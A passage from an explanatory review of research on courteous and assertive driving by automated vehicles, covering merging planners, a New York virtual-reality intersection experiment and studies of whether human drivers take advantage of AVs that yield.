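where the followers are the cars behind in the old and new lanes. Toghi and colleagues drew each person's φ from experiments on human preferences. Suppose changing lanes lets a driver accelerate by an extra 0.5 m/s² but costs the followers 1 m/s² in total. A driver at 0° changes lanes, while one at 30° stays, because 0.5 − 0.5 is zero. The simulated people could therefore be considerate to cars behind them, but even a very prosocial one would not brake to let somebody in from the ramp.

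Real drivers do brake for merging cars, as the through driver did in the Highway 101 example. If the simulated people had done this too, more merges would have succeeded with selfish AVs, and altruistic AVs would have made less difference. The simulation also didn't let any car stop on the highway or the ramp, so a merging car that failed to get in hit a barrier. Toghi and colleagues describe their driver model as conservative and limited. They repeated the test with a more adventurous AV as the merging car, and more than a third of its merges still failed when the other AVs were selfish. This addresses the merging driver's timidity, but the simulated people on the highway still couldn't make room.

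The same team's *Altruistic Maneuver Planning for Cooperative Autonomous Vehicles Using Multi-agent Advantage Actor-Critic* (2021) goes further and assumes, as a worst case, that every human driver is egoistic. *Learning-based social coordination to improve safety and robustness of cooperative autonomous vehicles* (2022) likewise argues that people's orientations vary too much to rely on, so AVs should guide the interaction. Assuming egoism is cautious for safety, but it exaggerates the benefit of altruistic AVs if many drivers would have made room anyway.

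Results for groups of AVs may not apply to a single one either. When only one AV was altruistic, 74.4% of merges failed, compared with 12.2% when all of them were. But the researchers chose starting positions where no AV could open a gap without the others. The comparison shows that cooperation helps when it is necessary, but it is weak evidence of how often one courteous AV would be enough on a real highway.

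*RACE-SM* (2024) instead gives an angle to the merging car. A learning program controls the car as it joins from a ramp, and the program's reward includes an angle between 0° and 90°. The AV in the example merge is also the car joining, so regard for others means choosing a larger gap rather than making room for somebody else. *RACE-SM* also notes that other researchers have used SVO to vary how AVs behave towards pedestrians.

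Noam Buckman and colleagues at MIT applied the formula to the order in which cars cross an intersection. A central coordinator starts with first come, first served, and swaps two cars if that improves the outcome for both, judged by each car's own SVO angle. Suppose the car in front would lose 3 seconds by swapping and the one behind would gain 8. The coordinator swaps them if the front car's angle is above 21° and the rear car's is below 69°. These swaps reduce total delay without forcing anyone to be generous, and because the coordinator announces the order, two courteous cars can't get stuck offering each other the turn. But the coordinator needs each driver's angle, and human drivers have to follow its instructions.

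### A limit on assertiveness

If an AV chooses by adding up costs, an urgent enough trip can always make it cut in, however courteous its weights. Suppose the AV in the example merge has an angle of 45°, which makes it choose the larger gap. If its passenger is late and the planner counts each of the AV's own lost seconds three times, merging into the larger gap has a cost of 4 and cutting in has a cost of 3, so the AV cuts in. A higher angle would prevent this, but an even more urgent trip could outweigh the higher angle.

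Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and automated-driving systems, takes a different approach in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that it published in 2017. One of the rules is that right of way is given, not taken. An AV with legal priority must still slow down if another driver fails to give way, and it may not drive into danger because the law is on its side. Another rule forbids reckless cut-ins. These rules act as limits on the planner:

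choose the best plan among those that satisfy the safety rules.

The planner cannot choose a plan that breaks a rule, however much time that plan would save, so the limit works with any of the three objectives.

The right-of-way rule matters most for the 2016 planner, which acts on a prediction that the human will yield, because the rule does not let the AV proceed on that prediction alone. If the AV is on the highway and a merging driver keeps coming, it has to give way even if its model predicted that the driver would stop. If the AV is on the ramp, it can signal, match the traffic's speed and move towards the lane, then enter once there is room. It can do this promptly, so the rule allows assertive driving but not manoeuvres that force somebody to brake hard.

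An AV could obey every rule and still be discourteous. It could delay each driver it met by 3 seconds, as long as they had time to slow down gently. If both plans for merging ahead are safe, a selfish AV will choose the smaller gap to save itself 1 second, even though this delays the driver behind by an extra 2 seconds.

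## Always yielding, never yielding or responding: a New York intersection experiment

A planner with a courtesy cost or a social value orientation (SVO) angle weighs how each plan would affect the other driver. Designers could instead give an automated vehicle (AV) a fixed policy, such as letting everybody go first, or make it respond to what the other driver does. In *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Chang and colleagues (2025) compared these options by having 50 drivers from New York City meet three AVs in virtual reality. As Scarì and colleagues point out, most studies of how drivers react to AVs have used vehicles with preset movements, so including a responsive one was unusual.

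### Three AVs at the same intersection

Participants used the simulator that Goedicke and colleagues had built for comparing driving cultures. They drove through an intersection with no traffic lights and a yield sign on both approaches. In three of the four layouts, the cars came from different roads. Both cars went straight in one, both turned left in another, and in the third the car on the right turned left while the other went straight. In the fourth layout, the cars came from opposite directions and both turned left. Yang and colleagues chose these from 27 possible layouts because they produced the most space-sharing conflicts in pilot tests.

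Each participant met each AV once in each layout, for a total of 12 trials in random order. The three AVs looked identical. Whenever the roads crossed, the vehicle coming from the right had legal priority. This was the AV for half the participants and the participant's own vehicle for the rest.

All three AVs started by matching the participant's speed, so that both cars would reach the intersection at about the same time. They controlled their acceleration with the Intelligent Driver Model, the standard traffic model that Toghi and colleagues used for their simulated people. They differed in how they decided to enter the intersection.

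The never-yielding AV drove through the intersection. The always-yielding AV slowed down, kept a low, constant speed until it reached the edge of the intersection, and then drove on. The contingent AV used a neural network that the researchers had trained on encounters between human drivers. While the network's output was against crossing, the AV kept slowing down and checking again, and it crossed once the output changed.

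The training recordings apparently came from a study that DiPirro, Devonport and colleagues also analysed in *Characterizing Human Feedback-Based Control in Naturalistic Driving Interactions via Gaussian Process Regression* (2025). In that study, 43 pairs of drivers in New York and 42 in Israel met at intersections where it was unclear who should go first. Timed traffic lights further back made each pair likely to arrive at the same time.

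The contingent AV goes when a person in its position would probably have gone. It has no SVO angle and doesn't calculate how long the other driver will have to wait. It may seem courteous because the people it imitates often gave way.

### Who went first

Yang and colleagues reported how participants felt and left the driving data for later analysis. In *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps*, Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues (2026) used those data to count who went first.

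| AV | Encounters | AV went first | Participant went first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never yields | 195 | 185 (95%) | 10 (5%) |
| Contingent | 200 | 84 (42%) | 116 (58%) |
| Always yields | 199 | 48 (24%) | 151 (76%) |

Despite its name, the always-yielding AV went first in almost a quarter of its encounters. It never waited for the participant to go, so if the participant held back long enough, the AV reached the edge of the intersection and continued.

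The contingent AV's results depended on the layout. The table shows how often it went first when the cars came from different roads.

| Layout | AV on the right | Participant on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 18 of 25 | 6 of 25 |
| Both turn left | 15 of 25 | 9 of 25 |
| Car on the right turns left, other goes straight | 8 of 25 | 8 of 25 |

When both cars were making the same manoeuvre, the one on the right usually went first, as the law requires. Geometry may also have contributed, because where people drive on the right, a car coming from the right has a shorter distance to the point where the paths cross.

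In the last layout, being on the right made no difference. This may be because the legal rule favoured the turning car, while many drivers think that a car turning left should wait. This explanation is tentative because there were only 25 encounters in each cell, but it fits what the participants said about priority.

### What the drivers believed about priority

After the trials, the researchers asked participants what they consider in traffic when deciding whether to yield. Of the 50 participants, 46 (92%) mentioned who arrives first, 36 (72%) mentioned where the other car is turning, and 30 (60%) mentioned how fast it is approaching. Only four (8%) mentioned the legal rule of yielding to the right. Most believed that a car turning left should wait for one going straight, whichever road it comes from.

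This belief is partly correct, although Yang and colleagues say it conflicts with US law. According to the New York State Senate's *Vehicle turning left* (2014), a driver turning left must yield to oncoming cars that are in the intersection or dangerously close. The participants mistakenly extended this rule to cars on the crossing road. Read literally, the rule would require two drivers turning left from opposite directions to yield to each other. The contingent AV went first in 20 of 50 such encounters.

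Arrival order also has some basis in law. The New York State Senate's *Vehicle approaching or entering intersection* (2014) requires drivers to yield to a car that has already entered from another road, and gives priority to the car on the right only if both enter at about the same time. The New York State Senate's *Vehicle entering stop or yield intersection* (2014) requires a driver at a yield sign to slow down, stop if necessary, and yield to any car in the intersection or close enough to be an immediate hazard. Both drivers in this experiment had a yield sign and therefore the same duty.

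The 8% also doesn't measure how many people knew the right-hand rule, because the question was about what they generally consider. In the Iowa interviews, most people knew the rule but did not rely on it.

Still, the interviews suggest a problem for an AV that follows the law exactly. If the AV came from the right and turned left across the path of a New York driver going straight, it would have priority, but most of these participants would have expected it to wait.

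### How the drivers felt

After each trial, participants took off the headset and rated how hesitant, relaxed and stressed they had been on five-step scales. Yang and colleagues analysed the 544 of 600 trials in which participants said they had noticed the other vehicle. Their statistical model allowed for some people giving higher ratings than others whatever happens.

The table shows how the two fixed policies compared with the contingent AV, in steps on the scale. The last column gives partial eta squared, the share of the variation that the AV's behaviour accounts for after excluding what the other factors in the model explain.

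| Rating | Always yields | Never yields | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hesitance | 0.39 higher | 0.02 lower (not significant) | 0.025 |
| Relaxation | 0.55 lower | 0.90 lower | 0.180 |
| Stress | 0.49 higher | 0.78 higher | 0.151 |

The always-yielding AV made people the most hesitant, and the never-yielding AV made them the most stressed. The contingent AV was the most relaxing and the least stressful, and people were about as decisive with it as with the never-yielding AV.

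The AV's behaviour had a much larger effect on relaxation and stress than the layout did (partial eta squared of 0.017 for each). Having legal priority made no significant difference to any of the three ratings on average, but this comparison was less sensitive than the one between AVs because it was between two groups of 25 people, while everyone met all three AVs. The AV's behaviour had a small effect on hesitance that varied with the layout and who had priority, so the average of 0.39 steps may not apply in every situation.

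Excluding the trials in which people had not noticed the AV may have made the always-yielding AV look slightly worse. People who drove through without noticing it presumably did not hesitate over it, and more of these trials involved the always-yielding AV (26) than the never-yielding (18) or contingent (12) one. But even if hesitance in all the excluded trials had been two steps below average, including them would only have reduced the gap between the always-yielding and contingent AVs from 0.39 to about 0.25.

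A preference for going first could explain why the never-yielding AV did badly, but not why the contingent AV did better than the always-yielding one, which let people go first more often. The always-yielding AV scored only 0.35 steps above the never-yielding AV on relaxation, whereas the gap would have been about 1.2 steps if relaxation had risen in proportion to the share of encounters in which the participant went first.

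### Familiar driving and comfortable driving

Yang and colleagues describe the contingent AV's behaviour as familiar. To check this, they asked people to rate how closely each AV's behaviour resembled real traffic, on a scale from 0 to 10. The contingent AV averaged 8.27, the never-yielding AV 7.41 and the always-yielding AV 7.30. The contingent AV's higher rating was statistically significant, but the type of AV accounted for only about 4% of the variation in ratings. People found all three fairly realistic.

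The interviews also suggest that familiarity isn't what made drivers comfortable. Of the 34 participants who commented on the never-yielding AV, 20 called it aggressive and 15 called it reckless. The researchers asked participants who reacted strongly against it whether they recognised such driving, and all but two said they did, from the streets of New York. One participant reached the intersection first, but the AV drove through anyway. This participant reported being very hesitant and very stressed, and gave the AV 10 out of 10 for familiarity.

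A few people found the same AV easy to deal with. One said that its firm decision to go meant "not a lot of mental power needed". Drivers knew what the AV would do and disliked it, which helps explain how it could cause little hesitation but a lot of stress.

Twelve participants commented on the always-yielding AV, mostly because they could not tell what it was going to do. One participant "just waited there until they eventually went". Another called it "pushy aggressive" and compared it to drivers who creep forward to make others hurry. Slow driving that the designers meant as yielding can therefore seem like pressure. The contingent AV drew few comments, and participants who were asked about it typically said it was fine or comfortable.

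### Response maps and the brake pedal

To see how participants adjusted their own driving, Broaddus and colleagues estimated response maps. In game theory, a response map gives the action that a player chooses in reply to what the other player does, and it usually assumes that the player picks the best one, as the 2016 planner of Sadigh and colleagues did. Broaddus and colleagues instead estimated the replies from recordings, without assuming that they were the best ones:

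driver's acceleration = *w*₁ · driver's recent positions + *w*₂ · AV's recent positions + *b*.

Acceleration runs from −1 to 1, with negative values for braking. The recent positions cover three seconds and end half a second before the action, to allow for reaction time. The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and the constant *b* are the values that best fit the recordings. The researchers estimated 31 maps, one for each combination of AV, layout and crossing order that had enough trials. They then kept the driver's path the same and shifted the AV's path to see how the predicted acceleration changed.

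In 19 of the 31 maps, drivers behaved as one would expect, braking as the AV came close, waiting while it crossed, and accelerating once their path was clear. Other maps showed differences between the AVs.

Sometimes both cars turned left from different roads and the AV went first even though the participant had priority. In these cases, drivers braked for the contingent and always-yielding AVs if these were close, but accelerated with the never-yielding AV because it would soon be out of the way. Participants' driving was smoothest here with the never-yielding AV, although it caused the most stress overall, so an engineer who looked only at braking could easily overestimate how comfortable people were.

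When the cars turned left from opposite directions and the AV went first, the always-yielding AV seems to have misled drivers. It slowed as if to let them go, then kept going itself. Drivers accelerated early, braked and waited, then accelerated again, which matches the hesitance that participants reported. With the other two AVs, they held back from the start.

These comparisons are based on few encounters. In the layout with two left turns from different roads, the always-yielding AV went first only eight times and the contingent AV nine times, compared with 25 times for the never-yielding AV. The few people who let a yielding car go first may have been unusually cautious, which could have affected how they braked.

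The maps also may not fit as well as Broaddus and colleagues suggest. They report that the mean squared error was always below 1, out of a possible 4. But a map that always predicted zero acceleration could not have an error above 1 either, because the true value is always between −1 and 1. The two worst errors, around 0.6, are therefore poor, though most maps did better. Each map also has 241 adjustable numbers, which is a lot to estimate from so few encounters.

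The maps are also rough descriptions because a real driver should react less to a car that is further away, and a linear formula can't capture this. DiPirro and colleagues used a similar linear model for pairs of human drivers, and they expect it to predict the direction of a reaction more reliably than its strength.

### Yielding or creeping

The experiment is hard to interpret mainly because the always-yielding AV slowed to a crawl but did not stop, so a driver could not tell whether it was waiting or coming. None of the three AVs was designed to brake early, stop short of the intersection and wait until the other driver had gone. The results are good evidence against ambiguous yielding, but they don't show that drivers dislike courtesy. Yang and colleagues attribute the hesitance to a lack of clarity.

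The contingent AV's better ratings have the same problem. When this AV yielded, it kept slowing down, which probably made it easier to tell that it was yielding than a constant crawl would have. The two AVs therefore differed in how they yielded as well as when, and either difference could explain the ratings.

The approach may also have added to the confusion, because each AV began by matching the participant's speed. A participant who slowed down to let the AV go first would have seen it slow down too. Matching speeds was a sensible way to create close encounters, but in ordinary traffic one car is often clearly ahead. The Delft experiment suggests that who goes first is then usually obvious, so an AV's policy would matter less.

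*A Real Bottleneck Scenario with a Wizard of Oz Automated Vehicle* (Şahin Ippoliti, Daudrich and colleagues, 2023) reports a study on a test track in Germany. Twenty-four people drove their own cars towards a narrow gap between two parked cars while what they took to be an AV approached from the other side. In fact, a person disguised as a car seat was driving it. In two conditions, a display on the front showed whether the vehicle was about to speed up or slow down, and the driver drove to match. In the third, the display was blank and the driving neutral. Each participant encountered each condition three times and rated the vehicle's social behaviour on a seven-point scale.

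| Vehicle's approach | Participant went first | Average social rating |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive, display signals slowing | 64 of 72 | 5.43 |
| Neutral, blank display | 32 of 72 | 4.90 |
| Assertive, display signals accelerating | 19 of 72 | 5.21 |

When the vehicle yielded clearly, people nearly always went first, and they rated it as more prosocial than when it gave no clear signal. They also rated the assertive version as more prosocial than the neutral one, but that difference fell just short of statistical significance (P = 0.06). People seem to have responded well to courtesy when they could recognise it, and clarity alone may have improved the vehicle's ratings.

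The display and the driving style always changed together, so the study can't show which mattered more. The researchers had also told participants beforehand what the display meant. One participant saw the signal for slowing but still waited for the vehicle to stop before driving through. In five trials, participants felt unsure because the vehicle seemed too fast for what its display showed. A yielding signal evidently works best when the car's movement confirms it.

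Drivers may want more than clear yielding. When Şahin Ippoliti and colleagues asked 24 participants what an AV should do if priority is unclear, 11 wanted it always to give way and 13 wanted it to react to the human driver. An AV that reacts to people can still be confusing, like the merging AV that Scarì and colleagues tested.

Adding two more AVs to the New York experiment would help separate the effect of clear yielding from the effect of responsiveness. One would brake early and stop completely. If people were as relaxed with it as with the contingent AV, clear yielding would be enough to relax them. The other would replay the contingent AV's movements from an encounter with a different driver, so it would yield as often and in the same way but without responding to the person in front of it. If it did worse than the contingent AV, responsiveness itself would matter.

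### How far the results reach

Each rating is a self-report based on a single question that the researchers wrote for this study. The participants were 27 years old on average, and six of the 56 people recruited dropped out because of motion sickness. Nobody could get hurt in the simulator, which may have made the never-yielding AV less frightening than it would be on a real street. One participant compared the always-yielding AV to a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco, which suggests that such stand-offs also happen outside the simulator.

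Yang and colleagues expect the contingent AV to do worse where drivers follow different priority rules, because it learned when to go from a particular set of people, but they have not yet shown how much worse. An AV that stopped early might transfer better to another city, since drivers could understand it without sharing a local custom, but it would spend more time waiting.

Yang and colleagues also conclude that developers should move from hand-built driving programs towards systems that learn the whole task from data. Their experiment does not test this, because the contingent AV was mostly hand-built. It used a standard formula for acceleration and fixed steps for approaching the intersection, and the neural network decided only when to go. The good ratings show that a small learned part can improve a conventional program, and a developer could add such a part while keeping strict safety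 rules.

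## Do drivers take advantage of a vehicle that may give way?

The always-yielding automated vehicle (AV) in New York confused people because it slowed down without stopping. When an AV has priority, the risk is instead that even a slight slowdown will prompt a waiting driver to pull out in front of it. If drivers learn that AVs nearly always brake, they may start pulling out whether or not the AV has slowed.

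### A brief slowdown before a left turn

In *Nudging human drivers via implicit communication by automated vehicles*, Zgonnikov, Beckers and colleagues (2024) had 19 drivers turn left across the path of an oncoming AV in a simulator at Delft. A truck hid the oncoming lane. Once the participant had stopped behind the truck, it moved off and revealed the AV 80 metres away, with both front seats empty. At its current speed, the AV would arrive in 4.5 or 5.5 seconds. It had priority, and the participants knew it was fully autonomous. They could turn before it or wait for it to pass.

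The AV held its speed for a quarter of a second. Over the next two seconds, it kept that speed, accelerated, braked, or made what the researchers call a nudge, which meant braking for one second and then accelerating back to the original speed for one second, or the reverse. It always braked and accelerated at 4 m/s². Each participant met every combination 20 times, for 3,800 decisions in all.

The table gives the odds that a participant goes, relative to the odds when the AV keeps a constant speed. The last two columns show estimates for a typical participant, calculated from the researchers' regression.

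| AV's manoeuvre | Odds of going | Goes, AV 4.5 s away | Goes, AV 5.5 s away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerates for 2 s | 0.46 | 13% | 48% |
| Accelerates, then brakes | 0.88 (not significant) | 22% | 64% |
| Constant speed | 1 | 25% | 67% |
| Brakes, then accelerates | 1.65 | 35% | 77% |
| Brakes for 2 s | 4.5 | 60% | 90% |

The braking nudge set the AV back only 4 metres, or less than 0.3 seconds, but made the odds of a participant going 65% higher. The delay alone would account for about that much, since each extra second before the AV arrived multiplied the odds by about six. Two full seconds of braking delayed the AV by 2.6 to 5.3 seconds. Nearly all participants would have gone if they had responded to the whole delay, so many must have decided before most of the braking had happened.

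The decision times support this. Participants who went pressed the accelerator after about 0.6 seconds on average, by which time a braking AV had slowed by only 1.4 metres per second. Those who stayed took about a second longer to press the button for staying. Neither nudge changed these times significantly. Two seconds of braking delayed the decision to go by 0.26 seconds, mainly when the AV had started 5.5 seconds away.

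Participants could also press a button whenever the AV's behaviour seemed confusing or weird. The vast majority of complaints were about the AV that braked for two seconds, and most of these came when the participant had stayed. The braking nudge roughly doubled the odds of a complaint, but complaints about it were still rare.

### How early a signal of yielding must come

Zgonnikov and colleagues explain the decisions with an evidence-accumulation model. The driver in this model gathers noisy evidence about the gap until the total reaches a threshold for going or one for staying. With the fitted values, the evidence changes each second by

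0.55 · (time to arrival + 0.005 · distance − 6.8) + noise,

with time in seconds and distance in metres. The driver goes when the total reaches 1.3 and stays when it reaches −1.3. It starts at about 0.87, two thirds of the way to going. The researchers suggest that participants leaned towards going because they had instructions to turn left every time.

Suppose the AV is 80 metres and 5.5 seconds away. The bracket is 5.5 + 0.4 − 6.8 = −0.9, so the evidence drifts towards staying from the start. The driver can still go, because the starting point is close to the threshold for going and a little noise may be enough to cross it. But if the driver doesn't go early and the AV holds its speed, the drift towards staying grows stronger as the time to arrival falls.

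If the AV brakes for two seconds instead, its time to arrival rises to about 8.5 seconds, the bracket turns positive, and drivers who are still undecided begin to lean towards going. The model therefore predicts two waves of departures, a large one within the first second and a small one later, and the participants' decisions showed both. When the AV started 4.5 seconds away, the same braking raised its time to arrival only to about 4.9 seconds, too little to turn the bracket positive.

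An AV that is going to yield should therefore brake as soon as the other driver can see it. In this simulator, a slowdown that began after one second would have come too late to affect most of the drivers who were going to go anyway, and many of the others would have been close to deciding to wait. Late braking also seems strange to a driver who has already decided to wait, which probably explains the complaints.

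The model treats each driver's first decision as final, so it can't show how long people take to reconsider. It predicts that 2% of drivers would stay even if an AV slowed from 15 to 2.5 metres per second in front of them, though real drivers would presumably change their minds.

Zgonnikov and colleagues fitted the model without data from the two nudges, then used it to predict how participants responded to them. The predictions matched the overall pattern, but overestimated the time participants took to decide to stay after a braking nudge by 0.3 to 0.4 seconds. Adding a separate response to acceleration did not improve the model. Participants seem to have judged when the AV would arrive rather than treating its braking as a signal, although the simulator's limited detail may have made braking hard to see.

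The researchers don't yet recommend such nudges. A braking nudge suggests to a driver that it is safe to go, but a second later the AV accelerates towards them. The experiment can't show whether people took advantage of the AV, because they never met a human-driven car that moved in the same way.

### Guilt, trust or movement

Drivers may pull out in front of an AV because they feel less guilty about delaying a machine than a person. They may trust the machine to brake, or they may just respond to how the car is moving, as they would with any other car.

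These explanations make different predictions. If guilt matters, people should take advantage of a machine more than a human, even when both are equally certain to give way. If trust matters, that difference should disappear when both are equally likely to brake, and it should grow when people hear that AVs avoid collisions. If only the car's movement matters, labelling it as automated should change nothing.

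The best evidence for guilt comes from games played for money. In *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine experiments in which people played with either another person or an artificial agent. According to the NOMIS Foundation's *Ophelia Deroy*, participants expected the agents to cooperate as much as people but exploited the agents more.

In one of the games, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the choice to the second player. The second player then chooses between 70 points each and 100 for themselves with nothing for the first player. Taking the 100 points is exploitation, because the second player doesn't have to predict what anyone else will do and faces no risk. Under the social value orientation (SVO) formula, second players share if 70 sin(φ) is greater than 30 cos(φ), which means an angle above about 23°. Someone at 30° would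 share with a person, but would take the 100 points when playing with a machine whose earnings meant nothing to them.

The effect is not universal. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared 600 people in Japan, who played this game or a prisoner's dilemma, with 604 Americans from the earlier research. The Americans cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with people, while the Japanese participants cooperated equally with both. The Americans felt bad about exploiting people but not machines, whereas the Japanese participants felt much the same about both. The researchers had predicted some exploitation in Japan too.

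Guilt and exploitation therefore varied together, as the guilt explanation implies, but a comparison of two countries can't show that one caused the other. The games also left out crashes and passengers, which both matter on the road. Because nobody could crash, it made no difference whether a machine would brake. And if an AV is carrying passengers, cutting in delays them, so even a driver who doesn't care about machines has someone to feel guilty about.

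### What happens when both cars are sure to stop

A small difference in how much pedestrians trust a car to yield can change whether they walk when a crash would be very harmful. *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians* (Şahin, Hemesath and Boll, 2022) gives an example in which a pedestrian gains 1 by walking, loses 1 by waiting and loses 1,000 in a crash. Walking is better only if the chance of the car yielding is above 99.8%. A pedestrian who is 99% sure the car will yield should wait and one who is 99.9% sure should walk, even if they care equally about the people in the car.

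The researchers then used virtual reality to compare trust with the other explanations. Thirty-six people delivered pizzas on foot and could either jaywalk through a gap in traffic or wait. The car at the end of the gap was either an AV, which participants knew would always yield, or a human-driven car, which might not. Participants could also gesture to a human driver, who then stopped half the time.

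With other factors held constant, people crossed 73% of the time in front of an AV and 26% of the time in front of a human-driven car. To make the risk of a crash equal, the researchers then counted human-driven cars only when the participant had signalled to the driver. On that comparison, people crossed 71% of the time in front of AVs and 72% of the time in front of human-driven cars. This favours trust over guilt as the explanation for the original difference, since people took no more advantage of AVs than of human drivers once they felt equally safe with both.

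The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because participants chose when to gesture and probably did so mostly when they already wanted to cross. This would raise the 72% and could hide some extra willingness to walk out in front of AVs. Social restraint may also have worked differently with AVs. With the risk equal, the presence of a mother and child made people 19 percentage points less likely to cross in front of a human-driven car but made almost no difference with an AV. This result may be due to chance, since it was only just significant and was one of several such comparisons.

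### Whether drivers need to be told

Studies of drivers also suggest that trust matters. *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025) describes a simulator experiment by Trende and colleagues in which drivers accepted gaps in front of AVs more often than in front of human-driven cars. All the cars drove alike, but the researchers had told participants that AVs avoided collisions. In a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues, people who believed in AVs followed a recognisable one more closely than usual, while sceptics kept further back. Neither group changed its behaviour when it couldn't recognise the AV.

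*Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles* (Soni, Reddy and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of gap acceptance on a real road layout, using a car that only appeared to drive itself. The estimated critical gap, the smallest gap a driver will accept, was smaller in front of the supposed AV than in front of a human-driven car, and it shrank further when the researchers gave drivers positive information about AVs.

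Drivers who are told nothing about how an AV behaves often treat it no differently from a human-driven car. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found no difference in how participants overtook another car when the oncoming vehicle was an AV rather than a human-driven car, although they knew which kind was coming. It also lists three earlier studies that found no significant difference when participants heard nothing about the AV's behaviour, and suggests that the smaller gaps found in other studies may result from what researchers told people. This seems likely, but Soni and colleagues' drivers accepted smaller gaps even before they received the positive information.

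Drivers can also learn about AVs by driving among them. *How do the recognizability and driving styles of automated vehicles* (Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah, 2022) analysed 95 people who drove a simulated route ending in three T-intersections, where they had to enter a major road from a stop sign. In most of the drives, half the traffic was AVs. On the way to the intersections, one group met defensive AVs, which kept 3.5 seconds behind the car in front, another met less defensive ones, which kept 1.5 seconds, and a third met both. The researchers call the less defensive AVs aggressive, which is too strong a word for following more closely.

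At the intersections, the gaps varied randomly between 3 and 10 seconds, whatever the AVs' style, so any effect of style had to come from what drivers had experienced earlier. The table gives the average critical gap.

| AVs met on the route | Entering in front of a recognisable AV | Entering in front of a human-driven car in the same traffic | Entering when AVs look like other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
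| Defensive | 6.15 s | 6.66 s | 6.53 s |
| Both kinds | 6.32 s | 6.76 s | 6.48 s |
| Less defensive | 6.86 s | 6.69 s | 6.31 s |

In front of recognisable AVs, drivers wanted a gap about 0.7 seconds longer if the AVs had been less defensive. They seem to have learned how these vehicles drove and applied this at the intersection, which fits an explanation based on trust much better than one based on guilt. Drivers who simply felt free to exploit machines would have taken small gaps in front of both kinds of AV. The AVs approached the intersections in the same way, so a simple response to their movement can't explain the difference either.

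When drivers couldn't recognise the AVs, the pattern reversed, and they accepted smaller gaps among the less defensive AVs. Reddy suggests that the drivers were imitating the traffic around them. This result is fragile because the test statistic, 0.131, was just above the significance threshold of 0.130. The tests also seem to treat every gap as independent, even though each driver contributed several.

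Neither the AVs' appearance nor their driving style affected the gaps that drivers accepted when analyzed separately, and drivers' age and gender had no significant effect on critical gaps. Drivers wanted gaps about half a second shorter in front of defensive AVs than in front of human-driven cars in the same traffic. This looks like drivers taking advantage of cautious vehicles, but the researchers did not test that difference.

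### When the label makes no difference

*Do Drivers have Preconceived Ideas about an Automated Vehicle's Driving Behaviour?*, by Li, Lee and colleagues, directly tested whether drivers respond differently to a vehicle when told it is automated. At the University of Leeds, in a collaboration with the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 40 people drove towards a narrow gap between parked cars while another vehicle approached from the other side. Before each of the 32 encounters, a message said whether the other vehicle was automated or manually driven. An experimenter behind a curtain pressed pedals to make the manual driving believable, but the vehicle always followed a preset program.

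Participants rated how safe they felt, how well they understood the vehicle and how much they trusted it. The label made no significant difference to any of these ratings unless the vehicle also displayed a light band to show that it was yielding. The vehicle's movement had a much larger effect. When it yielded, people rated it higher on all three scales if it moved aside, and this accounted for 54% to 65% of the variation left after excluding other factors.

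These results favour the idea that drivers respond to an AV's movement as they would to any car's. However, they only cover how drivers felt, because Li, Lee and colleagues did not report how people drove. A driver could feel equally safe with both vehicles and still be more willing to push in front of one of them.

An average can also hide differences between drivers. In an online survey, Zhang, Ling and Awad (2023), in *Driving Next to Automated Vehicles*, asked people to choose actions in traffic encounters that resembled either a game of chicken or a public goods game, in which everyone benefits if people contribute. People with an aggressive driving style and those in a hurry were more likely to choose aggressive actions. The effect of meeting an AV rather than a human-driven car depended on the participant's own driving style. The effect of the other vehicle's style differed between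 the two kinds of game, so people may respond differently to a cautious AV in different situations. The choices were hypothetical and carried no risk of a crash.

### Cutting in front of Waymo's cars

Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked at whether drivers exploit automated vehicles in real traffic. They used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, recorded by the robotaxi company's vehicles in several US cities. Waymo first released it in 2021, so the drivers in it had seen far fewer robotaxis than people in those cities have now. The researchers compared cars that cut in just ahead of a Waymo vehicle with cars that cut in just ahead of human drivers nearby.

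| | In front of a Waymo vehicle | In front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-ins | 706 | 3,172 |
| Median gap | 7.58 m | 9.57 m |
| Gaps under 10 m | 68.0% | 51.8% |
| Gaps under 5 m | 9.1% | 14.4% |
| Median speed of the car cutting in | 51.7 km/h | 37.7 km/h |
| Median speed advantage over the car behind | 6.9 km/h | 3.8 km/h |

The typical gap was 2 metres smaller in front of a Waymo vehicle, but the smallest and most dangerous gaps were less common there. If drivers were deliberately exploiting the vehicles' caution, we might expect those dangerous gaps to be more common. Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that the AVs brake reliably, which prevents such gaps from lasting.

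They consider two explanations, deliberate exploitation and an unconscious adjustment to vehicles that brake reliably. They take the larger speed difference as support for exploitation, reasoning that drivers were approaching the AV faster and expecting it to give way. But they define the difference as the speed of the car cutting in minus the speed of the car behind, so a larger difference means the gap is opening faster. At the median speeds, both gaps would have grown to between 11 and 12 metres two seconds later. A driver who is pulling away quickly needs less room, whether or not the car behind is automated.

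To check whether speed explained the result, the researchers compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h. The gap in front of the Waymo vehicles was still smaller, at 7.51 metres compared with 9.25. This makes overall speed a less likely explanation, but it doesn't equalise the speed advantage. The researchers also counted only the gaps that drivers took, not those they refused, so part of the difference could come from the gaps available rather than from what drivers were willing to accept.

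The recordings therefore show that people cut in closer to these AVs, but not why. To separate guilt from trust, researchers could compare AVs carrying visible passengers with empty AVs that brake the same way. Drivers who trust the brakes should leave the same room for both, while drivers who feel guilty only towards people should leave more room for the AVs with passengers.

### The cost of more or less caution

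Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that AVs plan for an extra buffer of at least 2 metres when cars in the next lane might cut in. The buffer would help an AV respond safely, but the larger gap may also attract more cut-ins. Reddy's thesis similarly warns people who set their car's cruise control to follow at a long distance.

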